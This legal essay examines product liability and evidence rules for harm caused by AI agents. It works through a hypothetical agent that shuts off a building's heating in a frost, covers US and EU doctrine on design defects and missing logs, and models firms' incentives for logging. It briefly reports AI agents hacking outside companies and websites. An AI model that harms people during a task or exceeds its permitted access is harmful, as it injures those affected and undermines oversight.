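California's rule comes from a 1970 accident on a building site at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Ray Barker, who had received little instruction, was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine that raises heavy loads on a fork. As he lifted lumber on sloping ground, the loader seemed to start tipping, and his co-workers shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him as he scrambled away.

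Barker claimed that the loader should have had outriggers (legs that stop a machine from toppling), a roll bar and seat belt, a lock on the levelling lever and a parking gear. The manufacturer answered that the loader was safe on the level ground it was built for, that the job needed a crane, and that Barker's inexperience had caused the accident. The judge told the jury that a design was defective only if it made the product "unreasonably dangerous" for its intended use, and the jury found for the manufacturer.

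The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 1978, holding that a claimant can prove a design defect in either of two ways. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, in which case the defendant loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The court gave two reasons for moving the burden. First, the manufacturer has most of the evidence about the cost and feasibility of other designs. Second, strict liability was meant to spare injured people the problems of proof they face in negligence cases, and those problems would return if a claimant had to prove that the manufacturer had struck the wrong balance. The court said explicitly that it was moving the burden of persuasion, not merely the burden of production.

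Today's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, follows the same order. The claimant must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury must then find for her unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's likely cost and disadvantages.

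Suppose a minimum temperature would add $40 a year to a building's fuel bill, and a frozen pipe does $60,000 of damage on average. The tenant's expert thinks the limit would prevent one frozen pipe a year for every 500 buildings. The vendor's expert thinks it would prevent one for every 3,000. The yearly benefit of the limit for each building is then

60,000 / 500 = $120, or 60,000 / 3,000 = $20

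The limit is well worth $40 on the first estimate but not on the second. If the jury finds both experts equally convincing, the vendor loses in California and the tenant loses in Texas.

Alaska has followed California, but few other states have. When the evidence is evenly balanced, either rule can put the cost on the wrong party. California's rule makes manufacturers pay for designs that may have been reasonable, which is a common objection to it, while the opposite rule leaves injured people to bear the cost of designs that may have been unreasonable. The court's argument about who holds the evidence applies at least as strongly to a vendor with thousands of test runs as it did to a maker of loaders.

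Ramakrishnan worries instead that product liability could distract jurors from how an AI developer tests and safeguards its models. The instruction directs jurors to the finished product, but much of what separates a careful developer from a careless one is in those procedures.

### What ordinary people know about machines

The consumer-expectations test appeals to claimants because it does not require weighing costs. In *Barker* the court noted that claimants could often meet the test with circumstantial evidence, even where the accident made it impossible to identify the specific defect. The same court narrowed the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). When Terri Soule's Camaro collided with a skidding car, the Camaro's left front wheel broke free and smashed the floor into her feet, breaking both ankles. She blamed the design of the wheel's attachment and the car's frame.

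The court held that claimants can use the test only if a product's users can judge from everyday experience whether it is minimally safe, whatever experts say. Ordinary people know that cars should not explode at stoplights, but they do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular collision, so the jury should have weighed risks and benefits. Soule kept her $1.65 million because the mistake did not affect the verdict.

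Later cases about airbags show when a claimant can rely on the consumer-expectations test. In *Pruitt v. General Motors* (1999), a driver complained that her airbag had gone off in a minor collision and hurt her. The appeal court refused to apply the test because most people have no everyday experience of airbags deploying. But in *McCabe v. American Honda* (2002), an airbag had failed to inflate in what the driver described as a head-on crash, and the court allowed her to rely on the test.

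An agent's vendor would cite *Soule* and *Pruitt* and argue that the public knows nothing about how language models handle weather forecasts. The tenant would answer that her expectation is about heating, which everyone understands. She seems to have the better argument. The same argument would be weaker against the vendor of an agent that reconciles accounts or rewrites a database, because few people have a settled idea of what a safe product does in those tasks.

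### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement is for claimants who know that a product failed but not why. A jury may infer that the harm was caused by a defect that existed when the defendant sold or distributed the product, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of other causes. A blender that shatters while its new owner is making a milkshake is a typical case. The reasoning resembles res ipsa loquitur, except that the jury infers a defect and need not infer carelessness.

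The claimant's main task is to rule out other possible causes, such as misuse, wear, bad repairs or someone else's act. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on their refrigerator's wiring. The defendants blamed grease on the stove, citing a fire marshal's report. New York's highest court sent the case to a jury because the family's experts had given detailed reasons for ruling out the stove. The tenant would have to rule out the boiler, the caretaker and the letting company's settings in the same way.

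Updates complicate this inference, which concerns a defect that existed at the time of sale. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful later, so there may be no fixed design to judge. Suppose the vendor sold the agent in June, updated it in December and now says the June version was sound. A court could treat the update as a new distribution by the vendor, which seems sensible. A change by the lab is harder to classify. The vendor is not responsible for a change the letting company made in its own settings, unless the design should have guarded against it.

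Variable behaviour is a deeper problem. If one blender shatters and thousands of others don't, its failure suggests a fault in that unit. But an agent that turns off the heating on one frosty night in a thousand may be running the same software every night. The vendor can argue that nothing malfunctioned and that all such systems have a small error rate. The parties then dispute whether that error rate was acceptable, which is a question about the design.

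Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) sets out the argument of Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, that AI calls for a new kind of defect. Courts decide case by case whether digital technology is a product, and the same online gambling app was a product in one state but not in another. Even when courts call the technology a product, they look for a defective condition, whereas products with AI components exhibit behaviour. Fault law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but there are no comparable standards for products. Duffourc proposes a uniform way to decide what counts as a product and a new category of "risk management defects" for products that exhibit behaviour.

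Such a category would suit variable agents, because a vendor can manage the risk of a winter shutdown well or badly regardless of what its agent does on a particular night. It would also bring the firm's testing procedures into product law, which Ramakrishnan would probably welcome. But a court that assesses how well a firm managed a risk is conducting something close to a negligence inquiry. If the claimant had to prove that the management was poor, she would need the same test reports that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The category would help her most if courts combined it with *Barker*, so that the vendor had to prove its risk management was adequate.

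### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would settle whether AI is a product or change what claimants must prove. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when a system harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The claimant would have to prove her case to the ordinary civil standard. A product that broke a safety law would count as defective,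 and after some accidents the court could infer a defect but would not have to.

For design claims under the bill, a claimant would normally have to prove that a safer design was feasible, as under the 1998 Restatement. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes an alternative route for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". Californians already have an easier rule in *Barker*, which they could probably keep using because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. The bill would help claimants most in states whose courts refuse to treat software as a product.

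Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorization, but could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). Critics will object most to the law applying to any suit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm, because developers could be liable under rules that did not exist when they released their systems.

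Disclosures that AI agents had hacked outside companies and government websites prompted a second group of proposals in autumn 2026. Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September that people who make an AI product recklessly should be responsible for the damage. He planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). By the next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

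Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence and much harder to prove than a defect. A victim of hacking would therefore gain little from this standard if she already had a good claim under state law. She might gain more if her loss was purely financial, since state negligence law often gives her no claim. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

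In the House, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is still a discussion draft.

Other drafts rely on a duty of care. The Trump America AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated in March, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a similar duty on AI firms and override state AI laws. For a Californian claimant, the wording of that override could matter more than the new duty, because an override limited to AI statutes would leave *Barker* in place, but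 a broader one might not.

The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill would supplement state law. It would treat a frontier AI developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses. In the heating case, the lab could no longer present itself as a distant supplier, because it expects vendors to build agents on its model.

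### The vendor in a Californian court

Suppose a heating engineer found the boiler working the morning after the frost, and the judge in Truckee accepts that the agent is a product. The tenant would first rely on the consumer expectations test. If the judge thinks the agent is too unfamiliar for that test, the tenant can use the risk-benefit test in *Barker*. The vendor would then have to persuade the jury that the fuel its customers save by having no minimum temperature is worth the risk of burst pipes, and it would have trouble finding an expert to testify to that.

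If an obvious malfunction caused the damage, a European court must presume a defect, whereas an American jury may decline to draw the inference in section 3. But if the letting company had told the agent to shut everything down at night, the vendor could deny a malfunction because the agent did as instructed, and the European presumption might not help the claimant. In California, *Barker* would still require the vendor to justify a design that accepts such an instruction during a hard frost.

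Under *Barker*, the burden of proof moves to the vendor only after the claimant has persuaded the jury that the agent's design helped cause the boiler to burst. The rule therefore does not help her if the boiler may have broken down by itself.

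## What follows when the agent's logs are missing?

A log from the night of the frost would show whether the agent turned the heating off or the boiler failed by itself. Not knowing which happened has weakened the tenant's case under almost every law discussed so far. If the log is missing, the court's response depends on why. The firm may be withholding it, may have destroyed it after a dispute began, may have deleted it earlier on a routine schedule, or may never have made one.

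| What happened to the log | EU product claim against the vendor | US federal court | California state court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Court must presume a defect | Court orders disclosure and can treat the disputed facts as proved if the firm disobeys | Much the same |
| Destroyed after a dispute began | Probably a presumed defect if a court had ordered disclosure; otherwise national law decides | Adverse inference only if the firm meant to deprive the claimant of the log; milder measures for carelessness | Adverse inference for wilful destruction; the burden may move for carelessness |
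| Deleted earlier on schedule | No presumption from the deletion alone, but proof may count as excessively difficult | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Never made | Presumed defect if the law required the product to have logging | Usually nothing | The burden on causation may move if the lack of monitoring was itself negligent |

An adverse inference is a court's conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep or produce it.

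### Withheld logs and Benavides v. Tesla

If the vendor has the log and disobeys a disclosure order, a European court must presume that the agent was defective. This presumption is poorly suited to logs because a log mainly shows what the agent did, which bears on causation rather than defect. The tenant would still have to prove that the agent turned the heating off. National law may help the tenant prove this. A German court, for example, can accept a claimant's account of a document's contents if her opponent ignores an order to produce it.

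If a firm disobeys an American federal court's order to produce a log, the judge can instruct the jury to treat the disputed facts, which may include causation, as established. But the claimant has to at least suspect that the log exists in order to ask for it.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

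The car had recorded video and sensor data around the crash, sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes and deleted its own copy. During the lawsuit, Tesla maintained that it did not have the data. The claimants hired a forensic expert, who recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then acknowledged that it had a copy. The claimants accused Tesla of hiding evidence, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

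In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The company owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). It had turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

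Nobody can tell how much the argument over the data influenced the jury, which also heard a lot about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. But the case shows how hard it can be to find a log that a firm says does not exist. The claimants had the wrecked car to examine and a claim large enough to pay for an expert. The tenant would probably find it harder, because her claim is for €40,000 and the agent that ran her heating was on somebody else's server.

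### Deleted a week after the flood

The letting company deleted its log after seven days, before the tenant's lawyer asked for it. An American court might not accept this as routine deletion. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone sends a letter. A landlord that sees a tenant's belongings under water can expect a claim. The company arguably had to switch off the automatic deletion that morning, and it could still have saved the log over the next six days.

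In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. It applies if a party had a duty to keep the record, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If a company loses an agent's log but its vendor has a full copy, the rule does not apply. If the loss damages the claimant's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage, such as letting her tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can allow an adverse inference or decide the lawsuit against the company only after finding that it acted with "intent to deprive" her of the log.

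The rule's drafters reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably know that it would hurt them. They did not think this held for carelessness, and Logikcull, which sells software for handling electronic evidence, quotes their view that even gross negligence "does not logically support that inference". They were right that a careless deletion doesn't show what the log contained, since a company that forgot to switch off a timer may have lost a log that would have cleared it. But an adverse inference also decides who bears the risk when nobody can find out what the log contained, and the drafters' argument gives no reason to put that risk on the person who did not lose it.

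Intent is hard to prove when a timer deletes the logs. In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a man accused police officers of using excessive force during his arrest, and a video of an officer using a taser on him was missing. The trial judge refused to give the jury an adverse-inference instruction, and the jury found for the officers. In 2025 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the result and ruled that the judge or jury must find intent more likely than not. The tenant would have to persuade the court that somebody at the letting company remembered the timer and let it run because of her claim.

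The older case law still governs physical evidence, which Rule 37(e) does not cover. Before the rule took effect in December 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence could justify an adverse inference. At least four thought it could, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. In those regions, the company might face an adverse inference if its plumber carelessly threw away the burst pipe, but not if the company carelessly erased the log. This distinction is hard to defend when both the pipe and the log would have helped establish the cause of the accident.

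The rule does not bind state courts, and the tenant in Truckee would be in one. Her loss is below the $75,000 minimum for bringing an ordinary state-law claim in federal court. States vary a good deal:

- California lets a jury draw an adverse inference from wilful suppression of evidence. Its courts generally do not punish the loss of electronic records through routine, good-faith deletion, but this protection ends once a lawsuit is probable.
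- New York's courts can allow an adverse inference for negligent loss if the claimant shows that the evidence was relevant.
- Illinois lets a claimant sue over the loss itself. In *Boyd v. Travelers* (1995), a worker blamed a propane heater for an explosion, and an insurance company took the heater away and lost it. The state's highest court let him sue the insurer for negligence, provided he could show that he would probably have won his original case with the heater.

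Claimants' lawyers in California want courts to do more than draw an inference from missing evidence. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* argues that a shop that erases the video of a customer's fall should have to disprove the facts the video would have shown. It relies on *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), in which a lawyer had let someone destroy his client's car, the main evidence for her product liability claim. When she sued him for malpractice, he argued that she could not prove she would have won that claim. The appeal court would not let him benefit from a gap in the evidence that his own negligence had caused. A court could refuse to extend the case to shops, because a shop, unlike a lawyer, is not hired to protect the claimant's evidence.

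The European Union's revised directive contains no duty to preserve evidence, and it leaves penalties for disobeying disclosure orders to national law. If a vendor destroys a log after a court has ordered its disclosure, the vendor has plainly failed to disclose it, and the court should presume a defect. If the vendor destroys the log the day before the order, it is unclear under the directive whether the court should do the same.

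German law is harsher on careless deletion than Rule 37(e). If a party destroys evidence, even unintentionally, and should have realised that the other side would need it, a court can lighten the other side's burden of proof or even reverse it. In 2005 Germany's highest civil court applied this rule to a car buyer whose garage had thrown away the turbocharger he was complaining about. The rule could also help the friend with the cello, who has no lease and has to prove that the letting company was at fault. If a judge thinks the company should have saved the log when it saw the flood, the company may have to prove that its settings were not to blame.

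### Deleted before anyone noticed the harm

A vendor may delete an agent's logs before anyone notices the harm. Suppose an agent that tidies a family's home computer corrupts 4,000 photographs in March, the vendor deletes the logs in April under its thirty-day policy, and the family discovers the damage in May. An American court would normally not penalize the deletion, because the vendor had no reason in April to expect a claim. The duty to preserve evidence usually applies only when a firm can expect a particular dispute, so a claimant would usually need to show more than that any firm selling such an agent can expect lawsuits.

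In the EU, Article 9 does not cover the deleted log because the vendor no longer has it, so the presumption in Article 10(2)(a) does not follow. The family has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the responsible firm, but the log is gone before that period begins. Their best option is to argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect is likely.

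Other records may survive. If the lab charges the vendor for each use of its model, the bills may show when the agent was active. In the flat, a smart meter might show that gas consumption stopped at exactly ten in the evening. A boiler shutdown on the hour looks more like a command than a breakdown, although the meter would not show whether the agent or a fault caused it.

### A log that nobody made

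A vendor could try to avoid disclosure by recording nothing. A claimant would argue that the vendor has still failed to disclose relevant evidence, so the court must presume a defect under Article 10(2)(a). She could add that a vendor should not be better off for keeping no log than for hiding one.

The directive's wording is against the claimant. A defendant has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, which excludes a log that never existed. A court can make the vendor compile records it already has, but not recreate records of events it never logged. The recitals also treat a product's lack of legally required logging separately, as a breach of safety rules. That passage would hardly be necessary if every failure to keep a log already counted as a failure to disclose.

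The claimant needs Article 10(2)(b), the presumption for breaches of safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. Recital 46 lists products without legally required logging among the breaches that lead to this presumption, which largely answers the objection a vendor might raise that logging only records what went wrong and doesn't prevent it. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, and logs do help firms notice dangerous behaviour before it hurts anybody.

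The recital concerns products that are "not equipped with the means to log". A vendor that built in a log but erased its contents too soon did equip its product, so a court might see the erasure as a breach by the firm rather than a defect in the product. A deployer switching the log off is also hardly a defect in the agent, unless the agent should have been designed to prevent this.

### Logging under the AI Act

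Article 10(2)(b) is useful only if some law requires the product to keep logs. The EU requires event data recorders in new cars, for example. For AI systems, the main logging requirement comes from the AI Act and applies only to high-risk systems.

| Article | Who is responsible | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer that markets the system | Make sure that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
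| 19 | The same developer | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer, unless it is a person using the system privately | The same, for logs under its control |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the first duty. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help developers and deployers monitor the system. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Articles 19 and 26(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, allow other laws, particularly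 data protection law, to set a different period for keeping logs. Banks and other financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's full regime. The Commission must write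 the logging duties into the machinery rules instead, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

The revised product liability rules start almost a year before the first of these dates. The German tenant's frost comes in February 2027, so the AI Act cannot help her, and it probably would not help her later either. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that an AI system used in heating supply is high-risk only if it is a safety component and its deployer is an officially designated "critical entity". A company that lets flats is very unlikely to be one.

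The first condition is less certain. The guidelines exclude systems that only optimise cost or performance, and the vendor would describe its agent that way. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another firm's summary, points out that a system can also be a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health or property. An agent that can leave a building without heat in a hard frost seems to meet that test.

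Even where the AI Act's duty to keep logs applies, a firm can delete them after six months, while a claimant has three years to sue. A firm can therefore comply with the Act and still have no logs when a claim arrives.

### The missing lifeguard

California's highest court has made a firm bear the consequences when evidence was never created. One morning in June 1961, Morris Haft took his five-year-old son Mark to the pool of their motel in Palm Springs. Another guest saw them laughing together on two rubber rafts. More than half an hour later, the guest found them both at the bottom of the deep end, and nobody had seen what happened.

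State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. The family said father and son could both dog-paddle and tread water, but the guest testified that Mrs. Haft had told him they could not swim. The jury found for the motel.

Justice Mathew Tobriner's opinion in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) reversed the judgment. The motel argued that a sign would have told the two swimmers nothing, since they could see there was no lifeguard. Tobriner replied that a sign also warns of danger, and that a motel which had provided neither a sign nor a lifeguard had to answer for the missing lifeguard. A lifeguard's main task is to rescue people, but he also sees how accidents happen, so the motel's failure to provide one left the swimmers without protection and their family without a witness. The family had proved that the motel was negligent,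 and the known facts strongly suggested that a competent lifeguard would have saved the swimmers. The motel therefore had to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. Because neither side had known at the first trial that the motel bore this burden, the court ordered a new trial.

Tobriner compared the motel with the two careless hunters in *Summers v. Tice*. The hunters had created the uncertainty about whose shot hit the victim only because they happened to fire together, whereas a motel without a lifeguard can foresee that nobody will be watching if a guest drowns.

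An agent without a log is like the pool without a lifeguard, except that a log cannot rescue anyone. A temperature alarm that records each reading and wakes a caretaker when the building gets too cold would be closer to a lifeguard. If a careful landlord would have installed one before letting an agent run the boiler, the tenant in Truckee could argue that its absence deprived her of both protection and evidence. This argument would help her more than one about a missing log, because it would no longer matter much whether the agent or a broken boiler had caused the cold. In either case, a caretaker who woke at midnight could have restarted the heating or shut off the water. The company would have to prove that the pipe would have burst even with the alarm.

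Her case is harder because no law required the alarm, and the opinion relies heavily on the purpose of the lifeguard law. The same court has kept the burden on claimants in cases without such a breach. In one, unidentified men attacked a woman making a delivery to an apartment complex, and she blamed poor security. The court held in 2001 that she had to show that better security would probably have prevented the attack, and that general expert testimony was not enough (PastPaperHero's *Saelzler v. Advanced Grp. 400*, a student guide, summarises the ruling). But in a 1974 case about failed brakes, the Supreme Court of California gave access to evidence as one reason why the defendant should prove which defect had caused the failure.

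### Privacy, storage and secrets

Keeping every log indefinitely would solve most of these problems but create privacy problems. A heating log can reveal when a tenant is asleep or away. The logs of an agent that reads email contain the private messages of people who never agreed to use it.

The largest dispute over missing logs involved ChatGPT. News organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement worried that it was deleting conversations they needed as evidence. In January 2025 the court refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, 2025).

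OpenAI called the demand an unprecedented violation of privacy. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He thought it permissible to infer that some users delete conversations because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The parties later agreed that the duty to keep new logs would end on 26 September. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), OpenAI still had to retain what it had already set aside.

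A promise to delete data does not guarantee deletion if an American court orders it preserved. The order intruded on the privacy of a vast number of people with no connection to the dispute, because the claimants could not say in advance which conversations mattered. The tenant, by contrast, needs only one building's log for one night. A firm that can separate its logs by customer and date can preserve that part and continue deleting the rest.

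European data protection law generally requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen observes that the AI Act's six-month rule gives firms a baseline for how long to keep logs from high-risk systems. The letting company has no such baseline and must justify its own retention period. Seven days is easy to defend on privacy grounds, but keeping logs for a few months to deal with possible claims should be defensible too.

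Data protection law could have helped the tenant. She can ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which probably includes entries about her flat. She can also demand that the company keep data it would otherwise delete if she needs it for a legal claim. Neither right requires a lawsuit. But she would have had to use them within seven days of the flood, when few people would think of data protection law.

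Storage is a weaker objection for agents that work mainly in text. Suppose the heating agent makes a decision every ten minutes and each entry takes 5 kilobytes. Six months of entries then take

144 × 5 KB × 183 ≈ 132 MB

This is less data than many phones record in a few minutes of video. Robots that store camera images need far more storage. A firm can keep the robots' commands for months and the images for only a few days, unless there is an incident. Tesla's car used this method when it saved a bundle of data as it crashed. The method works less well for an agent that corrupts photographs, because there is no event like a crash to trigger the saving of data.

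Trade secrets can also leave a deployer with an incomplete log, however long the deployer keeps it. A complete entry may contain the vendor's built-in instructions and the model's reasoning, which the vendor and the lab don't want a customer to copy, so the deployer may receive only a summary. The vendor could keep the full version under a contract that requires it to save the relevant part after an accident.

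### What a useful log needs

Standards bodies are working out what the logs required by the AI Act should contain. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, describes a draft international standard under which systems record routine operation, automated safety checks and interventions by people. For an error, the log should include the severity, any retries, the fallback used and whether the system alerted anyone. The draft also covers who may read, write or delete entries. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) notes that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final in June 2026.

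*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. In a fault claim, an entry showing that a caretaker approved a shutdown is weak evidence that he considered it. If the log also shows that he approved forty suggestions in two minutes, a court can infer that he probably gave the shutdown little thought.

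Even a perfect record of the agent's decisions would show the tenant only whether the agent sent a command to turn off the heating, not whether the boiler responded or was working at all. The log should therefore also include the boiler's status and the temperature in the building. A separate program should record commands as they reach the boiler, so that the evidence does not depend on the agent's own records.

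A log that a firm can rewrite after an accident is weak evidence for either side. A common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ∥ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ∥ joins the two, and H is a function that turns them into a fixed-length code. If someone changes the entry for ten o'clock, its fingerprint changes, and so do all later ones. A firm that controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as a time-stamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents but can later check whether the log still matches that fingerprint.

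This protects entries only once the outsider has received a fingerprint that covers them. If the firm sends one every midnight, it has two hours to rewrite an entry made at 10 p.m. The method also cannot reveal an event that the program never recorded, or stop the firm from deleting the whole log. The letting company would still have had nothing to show the tenant on the eighth day, except perhaps a fingerprint proving that a log had once existed.

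## How does each rule change what a firm spends on logs and limits?

Long before anyone sues, a firm decides whether to log its agent's actions and how tightly to limit them, for example through narrow permissions, spending caps or required human approval. It bases these decisions partly on what it expects to happen in court.

A firm that cares only about money takes care if this lowers its expected payments by more than it costs:

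c < H × (p₀q₀ − p₁q₁)

Here c is the yearly cost of care and H is the harm an accident causes. Without care, the yearly chance of an accident is p₀ and the firm's chance of losing the lawsuit that follows is q₀. With care, these chances are p₁ and q₁. Care can therefore save the firm money by preventing accidents and by helping it win lawsuits.

The gap between q₀ and q₁ can matter more than how often firms lose overall. Suppose an accident does €1,000,000 of harm, and spending €12,000 a year on care cuts its yearly chance from 3% to 1%. One court cannot tell careful firms from careless ones and finds against half of each. Care then reduces a firm's expected compensation by €10,000 a year, which is less than care costs, so the firm doesn't invest in it. Another court also finds against half of the careless firms, but against only 5% of the careful ones. Care now saves €14,500 a year, so the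 firm invests in it. Firms pay less compensation in the second court and have more reason to be careful.

### A landlord with four options

Suppose a landlord uses an agent to run the heating in a hundred buildings, and a freeze would do €1,000,000 of damage. Without limits on the agent, the yearly chance of a freeze is 3%. Requiring a minimum temperature and human approval for every shutdown would cut that chance to 1% and cost €12,000 a year in fuel and staff time. Logs cost €3,000 a year. In this example, they don't prevent any damage and are useful only as evidence in court.

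If there are logs, a careful landlord loses 5% of cases and a careless one loses 90%. If there are no logs and the claimant must prove fault, a careful landlord still loses 5%, but a careless one loses only 10%. If there are no logs and the court presumes fault, the landlord can rarely rebut the presumption and loses 90% of cases, however careful it was. Under strict liability with no defence, the landlord always pays. The example assumes that victims always sue, legal fees are zero and the landlord can afford to pay.

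A landlord with neither logs nor limits expects to pay 3% × 10% × €1,000,000 = €3,000 a year if victims must prove fault. The other figures are calculated the same way and include the cost of any logs and limits.

| What the landlord buys | Claimant must prove fault | Court presumes fault, landlord can rebut | Strict liability, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €3,000 | €27,000 | €30,000 |
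| Logs only | €30,000 | €30,000 | €33,000 |
| Limits only | €12,500 | €21,000 | €22,000 |
| Both | €15,500 | €15,500 | €25,000 |
| Cheapest choice | Neither | Both | Limits only |

If the claimant must prove fault, the landlord buys neither logs nor limits. Limits would prevent €20,000 of expected harm a year for €12,000, but they would reduce the landlord's own payments by only €2,500. Logs would leave a landlord without limits much worse off, because the claimant could obtain them and prove her case.

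If the court presumes fault, the landlord buys both logs and limits, because the logs let it prove it was careful. Under strict liability it buys limits but no logs, because proof of care is no defence.

The strict liability column also gives the total cost to everyone, since the landlord pays for all the harm as well as its own precautions. Strict liability leads to the lowest total (€22,000), followed by the presumption (€25,000) and the claimant's burden (€30,000). Victims also do better under strict liability. Under the presumption, a careful landlord with logs wins 19 cases out of 20, so most people whose belongings are ruined despite the limits get nothing.

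### If victims cannot show what happened

Even under strict liability, victims usually have to prove the causal link, and the ranking changes if they have trouble doing so. Suppose they can prove it in only 40% of cases without logs. Under strict liability, a landlord's expected cost is then €12,000 a year with neither logs nor limits, and €16,000 with limits alone. The landlord therefore drops the limits, and the total cost rises to €30,000, the same as when the claimant must prove fault. In this example, strict liability leads the landlord to use limits only if victims without logs can prove the causal link at least 60% of the time.

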